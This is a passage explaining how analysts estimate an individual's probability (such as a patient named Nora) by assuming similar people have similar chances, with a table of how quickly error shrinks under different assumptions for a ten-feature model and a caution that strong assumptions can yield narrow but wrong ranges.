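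For most patients and borrowers, the remaining option is to assume that similar people have similar probabilities. This lets an analyst learn about Nora from patients who resemble her without matching her exactly. Barber lists how quickly the typical error shrinks under different assumptions, and the table shows what those rates imply for a model with ten features.

| Assumption about how p depends on the features | Error shrinks in proportion to | Data needed to halve the error |
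|---|---|---|
| It follows a formula with a few unknown numbers, such as logistic regression | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| It changes smoothly | n^(−1/7) | 128 times as much |
| It has no sudden jumps | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times as much |

With a stronger assumption, the analyst needs less data, but the answer depends more on the assumption being true. If it is false, the ranges can be narrow and wrong. When no combination of features repeats, outcomes alone can't confirm even the weakest of these assumptions. The analyst then needs another reason to believe that similar patients have similar chances, such as knowledge of how the disease develops.
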